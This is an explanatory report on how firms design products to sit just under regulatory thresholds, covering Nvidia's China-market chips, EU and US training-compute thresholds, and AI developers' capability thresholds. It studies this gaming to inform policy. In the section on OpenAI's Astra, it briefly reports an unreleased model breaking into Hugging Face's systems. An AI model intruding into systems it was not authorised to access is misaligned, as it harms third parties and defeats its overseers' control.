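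| Utility factors corrected with on-road data | Reading | Add range that drivers don't use; aim for the proposed 80 km line | Strong for more accurate ratings, weak for cleaner cars |
| Disclosure of engine strategies | Reading | Omit a strategy or give it an innocent reason | Weak |
| Surveillance tests and larger fines | Reading | Gamble on not being caught | Sound in theory, little before-and-after evidence |
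| A slope in place of a jump | Product | Gain a little from every unit, real or not | Strong that steps cause bunching, weak on what slopes achieve |
| Nearly all leases counted as debt | Category | Shorten leases or tie rent to use | Strong for reported debt, weak on lease terms |
| A narrower definition of light trucks | Category | Redesign the vehicle to fit the new definition | One clear case |

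## AI chips built to export-control limits

Since October 2022, the United States has used numerical limits to decide which AI chips companies need a licence to sell to China. The US government fears that AI models trained and run on these chips will help China design weapons and plan military operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export rules, has revised the limits repeatedly, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has designed products to fit them. Nvidia publishes the specifications that the rules limit, so anyone can compare a chip with the limit it had to meet.

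### A slower link

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so the bureau evidently set both limits to cover it.

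By November Nvidia had a replacement for Chinese customers, the A800. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, its link speed was 400 GB/s and its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same as the A100's. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the US government's "clear test for reduced export control" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second assurance mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to exceed the limit.

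The export controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to get under. It slowed the A100's link, but cutting the chip's processing score by 4% would also have worked. The newer H100 scored 15,832 and would have had to lose about 70% of its processing, which may be why Nvidia slowed the link on that chip too. It sold the slowed version in China as the H800.

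A slower link makes chips wait for each other, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less data. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that some chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted tighter controls, reports that H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many American policymakers, largely on H800s and a later chip, the H20. The H800 looks like structuring because its link was less than half as fast as the H100's, yet it was almost as useful for training.

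### How the 2023 rule scores a chip

In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the test and added a limit on how much processing a maker packs into each square millimetre of chip. The new rule uses two formulas:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts both speeds on the same scale. In the rule's own example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The area includes only processing silicon made with modern, non-planar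 transistors.

Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, shows how the first formula works. Its data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but this assumes a shortcut that skips half the multiplications. The rule excludes the shortcut, which leaves 989.5 trillion:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The table gives the cut-offs for data-centre chips. A chip that meets any row is subject to the controls.

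| Level of control | Processing score | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters of chips in the lighter group could notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a full licence. The bureau then had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it.

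The bureau added density "to prevent technical workarounds", particularly to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each have as much processing power as one that scores 4,800. If each measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and the stricter controls apply. To escape the controls, the maker would have to enlarge each chip to more than 500 square millimetres without adding processing power, which would make every unit of computing more expensive.

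Weakening one feature of a chip, as Nvidia had done in 2022, was no longer enough under the new structure, because a chip now had to avoid every row of the table. Makers may still have been able to avoid the limits through a chip's category. The rule exempted chips that score below 4,800 and that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, although a buyer can still put a gaming card in one.

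### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its published specification lists 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and the chip measures about 814 square millimetres:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's score is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below the 3.2 limit that applies to chips scoring 1,600 or more. With 2% more processing power, it would have needed the bureau's clearance.

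The H20 uses the same large chip design as the H100, with much of its processing capacity disabled. Keeping the full area helped it stay under the density limit. A chip with the same score but an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2, so the rule would have restricted it even though it was cheaper and no faster. Japanese carmakers similarly added unnecessary weight to their cars to qualify for an easier target. The export rule, though, was partly intended to make computing more expensive for Chinese buyers.

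The next table compares the chips, using Nvidia's specifications for the main data-centre versions. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800, sold in China | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, sold in China | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
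| H20, sold in China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia cut link speed while the rule limited it, then restored it to 900 GB/s and cut processing power instead once the bureau dropped the limit. This reversal is very hard to explain except as a response to the rules. There are too few chips for a bunching study, but the reversal is as persuasive as the peaks in Japanese car weights that moved when the regulatory steps moved.

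### Why a weaker chip could run models faster

According to IFP, the H20 was about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a finished model). This was possible because the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth.

A language model produces its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when the chip serves few users. If a model's 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 times a second, and the H100 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 times. The H20 therefore produces about 19% more tokens a second, close to IFP's figure.

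The H20's advantage disappears when a chip generates many replies at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each reply. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous replies. Long conversations raise that number because the chip also has to read the earlier text from memory. Training depends most on processing power, and the H20 has only 15% as much as the H100.

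The bureau wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules mainly with training in mind. IFP argues that inference has since become part of how developers build leading models. Developers use it to generate training data and to let a model practise on problems, and newer models give better answers when they use more computing power per answer. The processing score therefore became a worse proxy partly because of a change in the technology, which Nvidia took advantage of but didn't cause.

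### Reversals in 2025

According to IFP, Chinese technology companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion by April 2025. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the limits. It also argued that the sales probably broke an older rule against supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers, which applied regardless of each chip's performance. To comply with that rule, the buyers would have had to divide the chips among about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700. IFP thought this unlikely because large data centres are more efficient, but conceded that every buyer could theoretically have complied.

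Nvidia disclosed that month that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Officials imposed the requirement by letter to Nvidia, which let them stop a particular product without first agreeing on a new formula for everyone.

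The policy soon changed again. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured the company that it would grant licences for H20 sales in China, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

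The H20 met the 2023 limits, but the government treated it as a threat in April 2025 and by August was prepared to take a share of the sales. These reversals make it hard to say whether the chip went against the intent of the controls, which is one of the criteria for avoision.

### A limit that firms can't design for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Previously, the bureau presumed that it would refuse a licence to export such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. That bandwidth limit is far above the H20's 4,000 GB/s.

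The bureau named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X scores about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. AMD launched it in 2024, before the bureau set the limit, so the bureau almost certainly chose a number that would include it. A bunching study that counted the MI325X would wrongly treat it as a chip designed to fit the limit.

Several conditions make it hard for a company to design another chip like the H20. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and the applicant must explain any change to its specifications since launch. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number the company has shipped to American customers, so a company cannot ship a chip to China if it has sold none in the United States.

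An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment. Under the 2023 rule, the bureau calculated each chip's score from the highest speed the maker claimed in its manual or brochure. Makers had little reason to understate that speed, because customers read the same brochure, but a laboratory can detect a chip that performs better than described.

An exporter whose chip meets the numerical limits must now still persuade officials, who also examine the buyer, its security and American supply. This combines fixed limits with case-by-case judgment. A chipmaker gains less from designing a chip to fall just under the limits when the bureau can still refuse the sale, although a chip that exceeds them still faces a presumption of refusal. The drawback is that the list of eligible chips will become outdated, and the bureau will have to write another rule to add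 to it.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that some were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they need a licence to supply these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if it operates elsewhere.

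Renting chips was harder to control because it did not count as exporting. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented chips in a third country, even if no one could legally have shipped those chips to the developer. Renting changed the legal category of the transaction, as the flat floor changed the category of the PT Cruiser, but it required no change to the chips.

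A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. In H200s, that is

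12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The rule counts together data centres that share work and data over a network, which addresses the unit-of-account problem seen at Enron. It also applies if an operator later switches chips to Chinese customers.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so whether an operator exceeds the limit can depend on whether its sites are linked. An operator with 700 H200s serving Chinese customers at each of two sites is under the limit if the sites are separate and well over it if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would treat the sites as one, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. This is ordinary legal advice, and separate sites may be less useful for training a large model, but structuring would begin the same way. Operators that already exceeded the limit have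 90 days to obtain a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how they will respond.

### Gamed, or working as written?

One view is that Nvidia gamed the limits by repeatedly finding features the rules didn't restrict and giving Chinese customers as much of them as it could. The H800 could train models almost as well as the H100, the chip it replaced, and the H20 could run them faster than the H100. IFP cites reports that Huawei's best chip had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, or roughly half of the H20's, so Chinese buyers could not have bought an equivalent at home.

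The opposing view is that the limits worked as written, because they kept stronger chips out and Nvidia stayed below them. IFP itself argues that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. The executive had an obvious interest in getting the bans lifted, but would have had less reason to complain if DeepSeek could easily work around them.

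The first view fits the H800 better, and the second has a stronger case for the H20. The 85% cut in the H20's processing power was substantial, and no software could restore it. How much the H20 reduced the harm depends on what its buyers wanted to do. The 1.3 million chips on order were equivalent to about 194,000 H100s by processing score, but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster, but that comparison counts every chip equally. For training, the order was probably closer to one Colossus.

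Both views also leave out chips that companies obtained illegally. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million silicon dies for its AI chips. A better formula would not have prevented this evasion.

How quickly regulators responded affected the result as much as the formula did. Nvidia took about a month to offer the A800, while the bureau took a year to revise the 2022 limits and the government took another 18 months to restrict the H20. Carmakers get years of notice so that they can develop cleaner engines, but early notice of an export ban mainly helps buyers stock up. Plans to control advanced memory leaked almost six months before the rule appeared in December 2024, and IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

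### What carries over to AI models

A chip's processing score is nearly as easy to check as a drone's weight. It can be calculated from a data sheet, every unit of a model has the same design, and a laboratory can test a sample. Nvidia therefore had little room to manipulate the measurement and responded by changing the product itself. This makes chips useful evidence of what a capable firm does when it can't manipulate the measurement. The firm finds the cheapest change that satisfies the formula while preserving what customers value and the formula doesn't count.

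AI developers could also design models to sit just under a limit wherever it measures something other than what makes a model useful or dangerous. A limit on training compute is based on a count of operations, much as a chip's score is. A limit on dangerous capabilities is harder to apply, because the result depends on who evaluates the model and developers can improve it after release. Developers therefore probably have more opportunities to game a capability threshold than the chip record suggests.

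The chip case may overstate developers' motive to stay under AI capability thresholds. Nvidia could lose $16 billion in orders by exceeding a chip limit, while many rules for AI models require testing and reporting but still let the developer sell the product. A developer would give up much less performance to avoid a report than Nvidia gave up to keep the Chinese market.

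## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer takes on extra duties once a general-purpose model has used more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) in training. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both laws let developers sell models above these thresholds.

Lawmakers chose training compute because models trained with more of it have generally performed better, a relationship that researchers describe with scaling laws. Compute is also a convenient measure because developers reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much a model will use before anyone can test what it can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the compute threshold a simple and clean but imprecise solution.

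### What a developer saves by staying under

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training data. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open models can take on more new duties than others when they cross the threshold, because below it they can be exempt from most of the documentation duties.

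Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after that date, its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

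In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. Any developer with a model above it must report critical safety incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

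New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue test. From January 2027, developers above that threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they will need annual independent audits from 2028.

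Smaller developers close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably have the most to gain by staying under it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. That suggests a cost of around $10 million at 10²⁵. A team of safety testers costs much the same for a $10 million model as for a $100 million one, so testing adds proportionally more to the cost of the smaller model. A company planning a 10²⁶ model would have to give up 90% of its compute to avoid the EU's extra duties, and would probably lose far more in sales than it saved on testing.

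### Counting the operations

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when training adjusts the model. Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text:

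6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

This total is 2% over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Cutting the model to 98 billion parameters would bring it just under, and users would be unlikely to notice the difference. A developer could make this change on paper before training begins, much earlier than carmakers can fine-tune a fuel-economy rating.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

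The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use either method, or another, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that really used 1.17 × 10²⁵. The developer must document its assumptions, so it can't simply subtract 30% from its estimate. But if two methods applied in good faith give figures just above and just below the threshold, the developer can choose between them. It can't lower the figure by switching to lower-precision arithmetic, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whereas the American chip score gives 16-bit operations twice the weight of 8-bit ones.

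### Lawful routes to lighter duties

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian sort the possible ways of avoiding the AI Act into three tiers by how much of the Act would still apply to the firm.

| Tier | What the firm does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Arranges its product so that the Act does not apply | Has a person make the final decision on an AI system's advice; keeps the AI outside the EU and sends in only the output of ordinary software |
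| Exemptions | Qualifies for an exception | Presents commercial work as scientific research; releases an "open" model that is too expensive for most people to run |
| Categories | Accepts the Act but aims for a lighter category | Markets an education product as a general-purpose model; keeps a model under 10²⁵; leaves the duties to a business customer |

The compute threshold belongs in the third tier, under what Yew and colleagues call "FLOP-gaming". They say a developer can build a small model that performs as well as a larger one, train a small model on the output of a large one, or spread training across many devices so that nobody can easily measure the total compute.

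The last method looks weaker than the others. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives the same answer however many sites the chips are spread across, and a developer usually knows both the parameter and token counts. The Commission also expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that they didn't know it.

The taxonomy lists possible forms of avoision, and Yew and colleagues wrote that there was "(so far) little documentation of avoision in the wild". They often relied on examples from other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year for "research". Their paper appeared in June 2025, two months before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, so developers had little reason to avoid them yet.

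### Getting more from less training

A compute limit reduces harm only if models trained with less compute are less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several techniques that weaken the link between training compute and danger.

In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student", for example by writing text for it to learn from. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without repeating all of the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can save up to about 90% of the compute. They estimate that model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, saves 20% to 76%.

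A developer can also use more compute when the model is answering people, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴. None of the compute regimes Ansari compares attaches duties to the compute used for answering.

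Distillation requires somebody to first train a more capable teacher model, probably above the threshold. It transfers existing abilities to models below the threshold more readily than it creates new ones. Using extra compute to answer each question doesn't require a teacher model, but the developer or user pays for it every time. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses 1,000 times as much compute costs a dollar. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but it would hardly deter someone with a few difficult and dangerous questions. A training-compute threshold may therefore miss some of the uses that worry regulators most.

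The percentages are rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, they come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Compute is expensive, so developers have good commercial reasons to use all of these techniques. A distilled model at 9 × 10²⁴ is therefore poor evidence that its developer was avoiding the law.

### Too few models to show bunching

Using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10²⁶. These counts do not show bunching. They date from before the EU's duties took effect, and they don't include the number of models just below either threshold.

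Even a current count would probably include too few AI models for the methods that worked on cars. Sallee and Slemrod had 1,221 taxed car models. If a smooth curve predicted two AI models in the band just under 10²⁵, chance alone would still produce four or more about one time in seven.

Researchers would also struggle to place each model on the chart, because many developers don't publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. The American car ratings were exact to a tenth of a mile per gallon, but an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ with a 30% margin of error can't show which side of the threshold a model is on.

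The Commission has better access to compute data than outside researchers, but its data may also be incomplete just below the threshold, where a bunching study most needs it. Providers above the threshold must report their compute to two significant figures, while those below it don't have to notify the Commission. The AI Office can ask a provider for its technical documentation, which covers computing resources, but developers of open models below the threshold can be exempt from keeping it.

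Models could also cluster just below the threshold for innocent reasons, because developers may plan training runs around round numbers, the size of a data centre or a fixed budget. The Japanese weight studies dealt with a similar problem by checking whether the peaks moved when the government moved the steps. Nobody can repeat that test on the AI Act yet, because the EU has not changed its threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still lists 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

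### Adding up every stage of training

The AI Act counts training compute cumulatively, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by dividing training into stages that are each below it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning, for training any existing model that the developer builds into the new one, and for generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Later work on a model by the same provider, or on its behalf, is treated as part of the same model, so releasing it under a new product name does not reset the total.

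Distillation is the main gap because the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens for a student. The student has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens in total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token.

| Step | Operations | Counts towards the student's total? |
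|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Writing a trillion tokens | 0.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training the student | 0.84 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Total that counts | 0.94 × 10²⁵ | |

The student is under the limit, although training the teacher took six times that much compute. The rule on discarded data could still matter. If the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens the teacher generated, producing them all would take 10²⁵ operations, and the student would be well over the limit. But the guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. On a plain reading, a developer could publish the teacher's text and leave that compute out of the count, though competitors could then train on the text too.

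When the same company develops both models, the student might inherit the teacher's classification. The European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student trained on another company's model would not obviously inherit the classification.

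Including the teacher's compute would close the gap but create other problems. A tiny model with modest abilities could count as a systemic risk because of its teacher's compute, and a developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting a model's compute figure by up to about tenfold to account for the compute that reuse saves. With a tenfold adjustment, the student in the example would count as 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the saving varies by model, so a fixed multiplier would be another rough proxy.

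### Models that someone else has modified

When one company modifies another's model, the guidelines use a relative limit, which the European Commission chose because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. As a rule of thumb, the company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission expects few companies to reach that level currently and wants to avoid burdening everyone who adapts a model.

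Writing about the American order before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They found that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improves performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. So small an improvement seems a weak reason to regulate someone as the maker of a new model, but general performance may be the wrong measure, because fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on a narrow skill, including a dangerous one.

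The one-third rule may also leave a gap near 10²⁵ operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company has added only 22%, so it doesn't become a provider under the rule of thumb. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or paid the second to do it, the model would have exceeded the threshold. This resembles the unit-of-account problem at Enron, except that here the two companies would have to arrive at the arrangement independently. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to regulate.

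### Designating a model below the line

The 10²⁵ threshold only creates a legal presumption of systemic risk. A model counts as a systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however much compute its training used. The Commission can also designate a model whose abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

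This power gives developers less reason to aim for 9.9 × 10²⁴, because they may end up with the same duties anyway. It works like the American government's power to refuse an export licence for a chip that meets the numerical limits. Under the AI Act, a provider above 10²⁵ can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced, so the maker of an unremarkable model has less reason to shrink it. The provider can't base this argument on safeguards it has added to the model, and it must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument.

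How well designation works depends on what the Commission knows about models. At present, only compute triggers the duty to notify, apart from a large modification of a model already above the threshold, so a developer below it can stay silent about a very capable model. If the Commission designates such a model, the extra duties begin only once it has informed the provider, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. Developers may also object that they can't plan around a power that depends on officials' judgement, which is the usual drawback of using a standard rather than a fixed limit.

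The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that governments be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold is hard because progress can justify either. Better training methods tend to make a fixed threshold too lenient, since models below it can do more each year. But the most advanced models also improve, so a model just above the threshold may now be far less capable than they are.

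### Testing the company instead of the model

A revenue test is much harder to design a model around, because making a model smaller would not change the developer's revenue. A developer with $495 million in sales would also be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. California's law counts the revenue of affiliated companies too, so a large group can't avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the law applies only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations, so developers still have an incentive to keep every model below that line.

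There is also a good argument for regulating the company as a whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a developer's security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it, which a rule that covered only models on the market would not address.

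The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but the main objection to it is that revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid California's heaviest duties. So could a research group that gives its models away.

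## Capability thresholds: do AI developers face the same incentives?

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than limits on compute or revenue are, but the best-known ones are not laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their own in a published safety framework. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, all three base decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring partly on whether tests show that a model has reached a threshold.

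Developers therefore have far more control over their thresholds than Volkswagen had over the emissions limit. Whether they have reason to keep models just under a threshold depends on how burdensome crossing it would be, who controls the test result, how easily that result can change, and whether outsiders would notice.

### Who tests and who decides

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025.

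| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | The company, with board approval | The company |
| Who tests | Its own experts, and outsiders "as appropriate" | Its own staff, with some outside testers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board | A committee of the board |
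| What crossing requires | Depends on the threshold; for weapons, filters on dangerous answers, access controls and tighter security | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its framework provides for early-warning tests with a lower alert level, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches the critical level.

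### The wording of one threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether a new model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines two ways a model can reach it. The first is to find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The model must do this against "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

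The definition gives no number for "many", so a model that broke into three well-protected systems out of twenty could reasonably fall on either side of the threshold. The result also depends on what the testers provide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the threshold as what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a tester who supplied poor tools might conclude that the same model was less dangerous.

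Other thresholds contain more numbers but are no easier to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because AI is doing the research. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to making models 9 times larger, doubling the pace fits two years' progress into one, equivalent to making them 9 × 9 = 81 times larger. Staff have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe, just as researchers can't observe the counterfactual in a bunching study.

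Capability thresholds are therefore closer to standards than to bright-line rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the lower cybersecurity threshold vague and found it unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards had to provide. Nvidia could calculate that the H20 was 1.3% below a limit, but developers can't aim that precisely at a threshold worded in terms such as "many hardened systems", so they are unlikely to produce a cluster of models just under the line. If they behave like the managers in the auditors' survey, who pressed for favourable judgements when a standard was imprecise, they would game a threshold by making a doubtful decision that a model hasn't crossed it.

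### What crossing costs

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

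The threshold accounts for only part of this. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the pauses began immediately after that, before the finding about Astra.

Some of the burden fell on customers too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, and that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake.

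Yet OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and, in the next sentence, the company's first to reach Critical. Nvidia could lose the Chinese market by crossing an export limit, but for OpenAI, crossing its highest cybersecurity threshold meant extra expense, probably some delay, and a product it could advertise as its best.

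OpenAI also had little reason to limit Astra's abilities. The tests that caused alarm showed large advances in coding as well as in cyberattacks, and many customers pay for coding. To keep Astra below the Critical threshold, OpenAI might have had to make it worse at coding. By contrast, a carmaker that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon gives up almost nothing that buyers value.

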